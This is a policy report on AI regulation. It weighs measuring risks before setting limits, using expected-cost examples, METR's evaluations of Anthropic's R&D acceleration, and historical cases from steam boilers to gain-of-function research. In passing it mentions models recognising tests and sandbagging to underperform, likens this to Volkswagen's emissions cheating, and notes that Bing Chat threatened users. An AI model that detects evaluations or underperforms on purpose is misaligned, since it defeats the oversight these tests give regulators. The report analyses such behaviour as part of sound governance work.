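Companies hold much of the evidence a regulator would need, and they have reasons not to share it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the cause. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies about putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence to give, even to a regulator who asks for it.

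Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Insults to a demographic group are fairly easy to notice and train out of a model, but subtler associations with that group can survive the training and are harder to detect. A regulator who acts only on solid evidence will therefore tend to address the risks that are easiest to study, which may not be the worst ones.

Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. An update in October 2024 said several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. This is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics for delaying regulation.

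Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules right away, because those rules produce the missing information.

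Casper and colleagues list 15 policies for gathering evidence about AI, such as registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and commissioning independent risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted one. Some developers may fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only if it persuaded policymakers, and that informing such decisions is the purpose of evidence.

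Anyone who sincerely wants evidence before limits should find this hard to reject. But some requirements take much more work than others. Registering a model means filling in a form, whereas an independent risk assessment can occupy several experts for months. Process rules also do little to reduce the risk in the meantime, because a company can document everything it does and still build a dangerous model.

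### The case for waiting to build

Developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Sam Altman once called predicting this beforehand "a fun guessing game". *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that guessing is not enough, and that developers should have to publish every assumption behind their evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Under this proposal, development should halt if the evaluations reveal an unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate.

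For a model that already exists, they discuss three assumptions:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong. Suppose a test shows that a model can't find flaws in a company's software. That result is reassuring only if the model would need that skill to break into the company's systems, and a model that can trick an employee into revealing a password doesn't need it.

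Barnett and Thiergart think companies may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators can study human attackers and give themselves better access than those attackers would have, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Justifying the assumptions is much harder when the danger comes from a model acting on its own. The model may find a way to cause harm that no human would think of, and evaluators would have to get close to the limit of its abilities without a human attacker to compare it with.

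Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions for models that don't exist yet. These include the assumptions about precursor skills examined in their other 2024 paper, and also that evaluators must track everything that makes models more capable and be able to turn this into accurate forecasts. A good track record would help justify the forecasts, but a dangerous model may arrive after too few generations of models for anyone to build that record.

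A long list of assumptions makes the standard hard to meet. If each of the seven has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9^7, or about 48%. To be 95% confident in the whole list, a developer would need to be more than 99% confident in each assumption. Real assumptions aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems acting autonomously. So if a regulator applied their rule strictly to frontier models, development would probably stop immediately. Someone who thinks the risk is high may welcome that, but developers could fairly ask what evidence would let them restart, since it is hard to prove that no undiscovered method would make a model more capable. Like the four milestones, the rule needs an achievable standard.

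The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the models, the data and most of the money. If they can't develop more capable models until a good test exists, they have a strong reason to help build one. If regulators must instead have evidence before setting limits, a good test can only bring developers new restrictions.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose a new kind of model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would do 100 units of harm. A permanent limit would prevent the harm but lose 6 units of benefits. Evaluators could build a test that detects 80% of dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm.

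A regulator who imposes the permanent limit now pays 6. If it never does anything, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

It could also let development continue while evaluators build the test, and impose the limit only if the test finds a danger. Suppose 30% of the harm would occur before the test is ready. The expected cost has three parts:

- harm before the test is ready: 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3
- the limit, if the test detects the danger: 0.1 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.48
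- the remaining harm, if the test misses it: 0.1 × 0.2 × 70 = 1.4

The total is 4.88. Alternatively, the regulator could halt development until the test is ready, at a loss of 2 units. This prevents harm in the meantime, but a missed danger later does the full 100 units of harm, so the total is 2 + 0.48 + (0.1 × 0.2 × 100) = 4.48.

| Policy | While the test is built | Limit after a detection | Harm after a miss | Total |
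|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit now | – | – | – | 6 |
| Develop meanwhile, 30% of harm comes early | 3 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 4.88 |
| Halt meanwhile | 2 | 0.48 | 2 | 4.48 |
| Develop meanwhile, 50% of harm comes early | 5 | 0.48 | 1 | 6.48 |

Halting has the smallest loss in the table, but not by much. Continuing development while measuring has a smaller loss than halting if less than 25% of the harm comes early, and a larger loss than a permanent limit if more than 44% does.

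The probability of danger matters at least as much. If 30% of the harm comes early, letting development continue during measurement is the best option when that probability is below about 8%. Halting development during measurement is best between about 8% and 16%, and above that the regulator should impose the permanent limit straight away. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that nobody can estimate such a probability well, but a regulator who lets development continue is still acting as if it were below about 8%, given the other numbers.

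Waiting for a test makes sense only if the test is accurate. If it caught half of dangerous cases instead of 80%, the expected loss would be 6.8 for developing meanwhile and 7.3 for halting, so the permanent limit would be better than either. The permanent limit would also be better if the test wrongly flagged 30% of safe cases. The regulator would then impose needless limits, adding 0.9 × 0.3 × 6 = 1.62 to the expected loss of both options and bringing it to 6.5 for developing meanwhile and 6.1 for halting.

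The test also has to be ready in time. If it took twice as long to build, halting might add a loss of 4 instead of 2, and 60% of the harm might come early instead of 30%. The total loss would then be 6.48 for halting and 7.28 for developing in the meantime. The permanent limit would again have the lowest total loss, although that loss looked too high when the test was due sooner.

The example leaves out a lot. A real limit might fail to prevent the harm, or a regulator might find it hard to impose one on a product that millions of people already use. The second problem favours halting. But a halt in one country might only move development to another, in which case it would prevent much less harm at nearly the same cost.

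### Can the tests keep up?

METR's time-horizon tests were already running short of long tasks in late 2025. METR thought limited data probably explained the 20-hour upper end of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, the model's horizon was only 27 minutes.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its task suite couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR therefore can't reliably tell a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon, so if a law required extra safeguards at 40 hours, neither the regulator nor the company would know whether the law applied.

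METR can build longer tasks, but models will improve while it does. If a new suite takes 12 months to build and time horizons double every 4 months, horizons will grow eightfold before the suite is ready. A 16-hour horizon would become 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. To stay useful for another year, the suite would need tasks of about 1,024 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work.

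Skilled people also have to do the tasks to establish how long they take. If three people each attempted 20 tasks that take 128 hours, the work would total 7,680 hours, or about four years for one full-time expert. A well-funded evaluator could hire many experts at once, but each attempt would still take more than three weeks of full-time work. The evaluator would do better to start early or build faster. If a suite took only three months to build, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in that time.

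Longer tasks don't help much when a model recognises that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did about half the time. This recognition matters most in propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave. In a capability test it is harmless unless the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

Suppose that a model's ability to recognise tests halves the detection rate in the earlier example from 80% to 40%. The loss would then be 7.44 if development continued during measurement and 8.24 if it halted, so both would be worse than an immediate limit. The effect could be much smaller if evaluators use many test situations, because a model that recognises a random half of them may still misbehave in the others. But if it recognises nearly all the situations that involve serious harm, perhaps because they look contrived, adding more won't help.

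### Measuring how fast AI speeds up AI research

Tests will fall behind faster if AI systems speed up AI research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Both Anthropic and METR tried to measure how far this had gone at Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic's September figures come from its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which says the public needs more information as the world considers slowing down. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it doesn't yet do any of the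 measured work entirely on its own.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic got these figures. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into categories. It then had Claude investigate how people and AI did each kind of work, and had a separate copy of Claude rate the degree of automation. Anthropic's own model therefore judged how much of the company's work it does, and outsiders can't check the ratings without seeing the records.

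Anthropic also reported that safety work got about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July. This figure depends on Anthropic being able to sort its own work into safety and everything else. IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure how much effort goes into safety.

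METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast the models are improving rather than who does the work. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and reviewed data on unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

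METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

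METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

METR's estimate is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work. If that 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the overall pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast, because 1 / (0.74 / 1.5) ≈ 2. That seems plausible if Claude helps with most of it, and METR was told that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. The calculation is crude because it treats the share of tasks as a share of time.

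Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls and one person's speedup doesn't speed up the whole company equally. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish.

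METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of a similar staff survey. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

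METR's main figure has weaknesses too. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

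Even so, specialists seem to have learned something from the investigation. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it included newer models that the public didn't have. A regulator who looked only at released products would have underestimated the pace.

A small difference in such a figure could decide whether a limit applies. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. If a law took effect at a factor of 2, this evidence couldn't establish whether Anthropic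 had reached it. Anthropic would then have to stop if the law required it to prove that it was below the threshold, but not if the regulator had to prove that it had reached it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

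The public can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that appeared in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

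That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not necessarily from a government. Casper and colleagues propose giving the public a redacted version of such documents and the authorities a complete one. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

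## Did measurement come before limits in other regulated technologies?

Governments have had to decide whether to measure or set limits first for steam boilers, radiation, industrial chemicals and car exhaust. The historians and auditors who studied these cases weren't writing about AI, so applying their findings to AI is this report's interpretation. Nancy Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* comes a little closer, since it compares boilers with software in general.

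### Steam boilers

In 1824 the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. Members of the House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats, but the proposal died. They had almost no information about engines or boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

After another explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. According to Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, the institute's researchers ran careful experiments between 1831 and 1836, including some in which they blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the common belief that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. They also showed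 that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. Research had come first, but Congress made poor use of it. The law required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave no criteria for passing or failing them. Inspectors had little reason to be strict, because their only income from the work was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of this law on explosions or deaths.

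A second law, in 1852, required a hydrostatic test every year. The inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the level used in service, and the service pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could run this test without knowing why boilers exploded, which mattered because people were still confused about the causes. The Franklin Institute's report had an initial printing of only 500 copies, and few people working on the rivers knew of it.

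On the western rivers, explosions per person-mile were about 74% lower in the eight years after 1852 than in the eight years before. The 1852 law doesn't explain the whole drop, since the rate had already fallen by about 80% between the late 1820s and the eight years before the law, as boats acquired better gauges and pumps that kept water flowing to the boilers while docked. Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the law, and found that the actual rate from 1853 to 1860 averaged about 63% below their projection. They can't rule out other causes, and they suspect that federal research improved safety more than federal rules did.

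Their figures imply about 1,560 deaths from explosions on these rivers between 1839 and 1852, under the weak law. If a law like the 1852 one had cut deaths by 63% from the start, it would have saved about 1,000 people. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the equipment the 1852 law required became practical only around 1850.

The second law brought problems of its own. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury introduced a patented safety guard that proved a failure and that working engineers fought. Requiring a boiler to withstand a set pressure, rather than requiring a particular device, leaves builders free to find a better design.

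### Radiation

Wilhelm Roentgen announced the discovery of X-rays in 1895, and reports of injuries followed within a year. Lambert's *Radiation*, a history published by the European Environment Agency, describes protective rules that came before any agreed way to measure exposure. In the early 1900s William Rollins, a Boston dentist, proposed placing a photographic plate outside the X-ray tube and judging the shielding good enough if the plate didn't fog within seven minutes. The German Radiological Society published safety rules in 1913, 15 years before radiologists adopted the roentgen as a common unit.

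A common unit allowed committees to set numerical limits. In 1934 an international committee set a "tolerance dose" for workers of 0.2 roentgens a day, and an American committee halved it in 1936, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996). By then, doctors had attributed the cancer deaths of more than 200 radiologists to radiation.

The roentgen measures exposure, but a regulator also needs to know how much harm a given exposure does. The early limits aimed to prevent immediate injuries such as burns, because the people who set them didn't realise that cancer could follow many years later. An expert meeting concluded only in 1949 that any exposure might carry some risk. The American limit of 0.1 roentgens a day comes to about 30 roentgens in a working year, or roughly 300 millisieverts in modern units. Lambert gives the present limit for workers as 20 millisieverts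 a year, about a fifteenth as much.

People kept using X-rays throughout, often with no limit at all. In the 1940s and 1950s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed children's feet inside their shoes, at up to 1 roentgen a minute. At that rate, a shop assistant who stood in the beam for one minute would have received as much radiation as the American limit allowed a radiation worker in ten days. The limits were only recommendations, and Britain had no specific legal rules on radiation safety until 1961.

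Doctors also X-rayed pregnant women to measure the pelvis. Rollins had warned against this at the start of the century, but the epidemiologist Alice Stewart and her colleagues did not publish evidence linking it to childhood leukaemia until 1958. Other doctors did not believe her at first. Lambert cites a later estimate that the practice had caused about 75 childhood cancers a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

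The radiation case supports setting a provisional limit early, even though the first limits were much too high. Once everyone used the same unit, committees could lower the limit as they learned more about the harm. The case also shows the danger of mistaking a good measure of exposure for a good measure of risk.

### Industrial chemicals

With chemicals, the United States and the European Union tried opposite orders. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) couldn't require a company to test a chemical until the agency had shown that existing data were insufficient, and either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment might be substantially exposed to large quantities of it. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called this a "classic Catch-22", because the EPA needed evidence of possible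 harm before it could order the tests that would provide that evidence.

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2007 it had required tests of about 200 of them, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Each testing rule took 2 to 10 years. Companies had to notify the EPA of new chemicals but didn't have to test them, and only about 15% of the notices included health or safety data. For the rest, the EPA often had to estimate the hazard from tests of similar chemicals.

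Good evidence wasn't always enough to restrict a chemical either. In 1989 the EPA ordered companies to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer. A court overturned the rule two years later for lack of "substantial evidence". GAO reported that by 2009 the EPA had used its power to control unreasonable risks to restrict only five existing chemicals. The law also required the EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that would work. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) counts this requirement among the law's most debilitating features.

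The European rules, known as REACH, took effect in 2007 and made companies responsible for supplying data. Article 5, in the law's *Registration of Substances* (2020) section, is titled "No data, no market" and bars companies from making or selling a covered substance until they have registered it. The duty generally starts at one tonne a year, and companies must supply more data for larger quantities. REACH Online's *Registration of Substances* also includes an exemption for research on products and processes, so a company can develop a substance before it has all the data needed to sell it.

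The rule was less strict at first than the slogan suggests. Chemicals already in use could stay on the market during a phase-in that ended in 2018. Companies had registered 21,551 substances by the deadline, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH* (2018). The European Chemicals Agency had expected 30,000, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018).

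Cefic, the industry's trade body, put the cost of complying at over €2 billion, or about €93,000 per registered substance. The benefits are much less clear. The European Commission cites an estimate that they could reach €50 billion over 25 years, but by 2018 nobody had updated that figure for the law as a whole.

REACH produced far more data than the American law, though some of it came from existing results or predictions from scientific models rather than new tests. Getting companies to submit good data was harder than getting them to submit a lot of it. The European Environmental Bureau's *Chemical Evaluation report* describes checks covering 700 substances, about 3% of those registered, and the European Chemicals Agency has published advice to companies on improving their submissions. A rule of this kind gives companies a strong reason to submit data, but a regulator still has to check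 its quality.

The United States moved towards the European order in 2016. Under the new law, the EPA can require tests more quickly and must reach a finding on a new chemical's safety before it goes on sale, according to EPA's *Highlights of Key Provisions in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 114-182* adds that the EPA no longer weighs costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. The law set a modest pace for existing chemicals, requiring at least 20 evaluations to be under way within three and a half years, and companies could generally go on selling those chemicals in the meantime.

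### Car exhaust

Engineers could measure car emissions before they could build cars that met strict limits. In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade. No mass-produced car could achieve this at the time, but engineers could already test for it by running a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and measuring how much of each pollutant it emitted per mile.

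The EPA and Congress later gave manufacturers more time. Even so, most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and the full limits on carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel took effect in the early 1980s. The delay allowed several more years of pollution above the original targets, and older cars stayed on the road in any case. An AI rule built the same way might set a maximum jailbreak success rate that no company can meet today and give companies three years to reach it.

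Manufacturers can also cheat on a fixed test. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

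Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written software that recognised tests. AI evaluators face a similar problem, but a model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.

### Calls for evidence as a way to delay

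Some industries have asked for more evidence mainly to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, they argue, industry promoted biased research that cast doubt on the risk, then said there wasn't enough evidence to act.

They print three statements with the subject removed to show how similar the language can be, and readers have to guess which came from the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries and which from recent debates about AI. They also cite *The Grey Hoodie Project*, in which Abdalla and Abdalla compared the influence of technology companies on AI research with that of tobacco companies on health research. Most of the computer science academics in that study had received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

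The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but an honest scientist with too little data would use many of the same words. Funding research isn't proof of honesty either, since tobacco companies funded plenty of it. A better test would be to ask the company, before the research begins, what result would persuade it to accept a limit, and to write down the answer. A company that won't name any such result is probably seeking delay.

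### The cases compared

| Case | What people could measure | First limits | Use meanwhile | What the order cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Causes of explosions, from experiments in 1831–36 | Weak law in 1838, pressure cap and yearly tests in 1852 | Continued | About 1,560 deaths on western rivers in 1839–52, many of them avoidable |
| Radiation | Burns from 1896, exposure in a common unit from 1928, cancer risk mostly after 1945 | Advice in 1913, daily doses in 1934 | Continued | More than 200 radiologists' deaths by 1934, then childhood cancers |
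| Chemicals, US | Toxicity, but the EPA had to justify each testing rule | Law of 1976, with five existing chemicals restricted by 2009 | Continued | About 62,000 chemicals in use, of which the EPA had required tests for 200 by 2007 |
| Chemicals, EU | Toxicity, with companies supplying the data | Registration from 2007 | Existing chemicals stayed on sale until their deadlines | Over €2 billion for industry |
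| Car exhaust | Pollution per mile on a standard test | Law of 1970, for cars of the mid-1970s | Older cars stayed on the road | Missed deadlines, and later a test that manufacturers could cheat |

Only the European chemicals rule required data before a product could be sold, and it gave products already on the market years to comply. In the other cases, people kept using the technology while researchers studied it, and much of the evidence came from people it injured. These cases therefore offer little support for the idea that regulators can safely wait for good measurement before setting limits. They also don't show that a complete halt would have been better, since a ban on X-rays in 1896 would have done patients great harm.

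The boiler and car cases also suggest that a limit can work before anyone fully understands the hazard, if inspectors can test the product directly. The weak boiler law came after two years of published science but failed because it lacked such a test.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A pound of pressure or a gram of exhaust is the same quantity in every year and country, but the roentgen, a unit of radiation exposure, took work to standardize. The biographical article *Lauriston Taylor* quotes a tribute crediting the American physicist with doing more than anyone to make a roentgen "in fact the same quantity" everywhere. AI evaluators have no comparable unit. A model's score on a cyber test depends on its token budget and scaffold, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. A regulator could fix the test conditions by law, as Congress and the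 EPA did for cars, but better elicitation would soon make those conditions unrealistic.

Toxicity has no single unit either, and regulators manage with a set of separate tests. But a chemical doesn't change after it is tested, so data on benzene from 1990 are still valid. Data on one AI model are much less useful for judging its successor. The EPA's method of assessing a new chemical from data on similar ones would be riskier with AI, because a new model may have a skill that earlier ones lacked.

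AI also changes much faster than the older technologies did. Langlois and colleagues report that the western steamboat engine had its essential features by the end of the 1830s, so inspectors in 1852 were testing much the same machine that Congress had tried to regulate 14 years earlier. The EPA's quickest testing rule took two years. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in that time. An AI regulator working at the EPA's pace would finish its rule for one model after several newer generations had replaced it.

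People could also count the harm from the older technologies. Newspapers reported the explosions, and historians later worked out the risk per mile. Radiation's effects took longer to appear, but doctors could still compare exposed people with others. Regulators can count some AI harms, such as fraud or break-ins, in the same way. They can't count a catastrophe that has never happened, and a long record without one is weak evidence that one won't happen. Casper and colleagues make this point with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch.

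Even with boilers, Congress acted in response to a disaster rather than the accident figures. It passed the 1838 law after a single explosion killed 151 people. The risk per mile was falling for most of the period, and Langlois and colleagues estimate that it was of the same order as the risk of travelling by car for most of the 20th century. AI legislation may also have to wait for a disaster, but legislators can't assume the first one will be small enough to learn from.

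## Have other fields restricted development while allowing safety tests?

Governments, and in one case scientists themselves, have tried to stop some work in nuclear weapons, virology, genetic engineering and medicine while letting the rest continue. In these fields, people looking for danger often used the same methods as people developing something new. A law can easily restrict one activity and not the other when they are different jobs, such as making boilers and inspecting them.

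### Nuclear weapons

The United States suspended nuclear weapons tests on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union did the same after two more tests in November. President Eisenhower said that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, but his government had no policy on which experiments qualified. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how a safety problem forced the government to adopt one.

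A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive that squeezes uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. A weapon is "one-point safe" if there can't be a nuclear explosion when the ordinary explosive goes off at a single point, as might happen in a plane crash. Designers in the 1950s couldn't reliably predict this with computers, so they set weapons off to find out. More than a third of the 29 tests that the Los Alamos laboratory ran on a new type of design between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests. Some safety tests released a lot of nuclear energy, so an exemption for anything called a safety test would have allowed nuclear explosions.

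In June 1959, two Los Alamos scientists warned that several weapons in or about to enter the stockpile might not be one-point safe. The laboratory proposed to test them with most of the uranium or plutonium removed. The first test would use too little for any chain reaction, and each later test would use slightly more. The tests would stop before the energy released reached an agreed limit. Eisenhower approved the plan on the understanding that the nuclear reaction in each experiment would release no more energy than a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos ran 35 of these "hydronuclear" experiments in 1960 and 1961. The largest release was equivalent to 0.4 pounds of high explosive, about ten times the next largest.

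The limit worked because researchers could test safety at much lower energies than they needed to test the main design feature of the new weapons. They can detect whether a chain reaction has begun when it has released almost no energy. But the new weapons used a small fusion reaction to boost the explosion, and that reaction starts only after fission has released a great deal of energy. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that hydronuclear experiments contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons. That is a little too strong, since the measurements can help correct the computer codes that designers use for full-scale weapons. Los Alamos also ran some of the experiments to learn how uranium and plutonium behave under compression, and the programme kept a testing team in practice until full tests resumed in late 1961.

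Only the American government policed the limit. The experiments took place in secret, 50 to 100 feet underground, and few people outside Los Alamos knew of them until Eisenhower's science adviser published his memoirs in 1976. The Soviet Union had no way to check that the experiments were as small as the laboratory said.

The moratorium still held up some safety work. The laboratory could make one weapon safer because it happened to have fully tested a safer version beforehand. For another weapon, the experiments showed what a safe design would look like but not how powerful it would be, and the laboratory could introduce it only after testing resumed. Thorn and Westervelt credit the first fix with making a nuclear explosion over a thousand times less likely when a bomber crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966. Outsiders can't check that figure because the details are secret, and Thorn and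 Westervelt wrote for a weapons laboratory and wanted to show that test bans are risky.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set a stricter limit. It bans all nuclear explosions, however small, which the United States takes to mean that no experiment may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, then N neutrons become N × kⁿ after n generations. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, after 1,000 generations:

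- with k = 1.01, there are about 21 million neutrons
- with k = 0.99, there are almost certainly none left.

American weapons laboratories replaced nuclear test explosions with computer simulations, powerful lasers, and experiments that don't produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. This work helps them maintain old warheads, but it also preserves the skills and tools for designing new ones.

The k = 1 limit is precise but hard to verify. The treaty's worldwide network of sensors detects ordinary nuclear explosions well, but it can't distinguish an experiment slightly above the limit from one slightly below. The United States has accused Russia of exceeding the limit, which Russia denies. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it.

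### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. For example, researchers might change a flu virus to learn which mutations would let it spread between mammals. In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

The pause covered projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Researchers could keep testing natural viruses unless they expected the tests to have this effect. They could also work with isolated genes and computer models.

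The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the same pause as applying to projects whose "intent" is to make a virus more dangerous. The difference between the two wordings matters for research on MERS. The virus doesn't make ordinary mice ill, so researchers may adapt it to mice before testing vaccines and drugs on them. These researchers don't intend to make the virus more dangerous, but they can reasonably expect it to become more harmful to mice, which are mammals.

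That work was among the first to be stopped. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that MERS researchers told a meeting at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that this was a bad time to go without a small-animal model, since a dozen more people had caught the disease in recent weeks. A flu researcher, Stacey Schultz-Cherry, said her order to stop work also covered surveillance of the flu viruses then circulating. The following month, HHS wrote that such surveillance should generally continue. Officials had either made the pause too broad at first or explained it badly.

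The agencies that funded the research decided which projects the pause covered. NIH began with 18 and discussed the details of each with its researchers. Work under contract had to stop, while researchers with grants were asked to stop voluntarily. An agency's head could make an exception for research urgently necessary for public health or national security. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had initially halted 21 projects and that NIH had since made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

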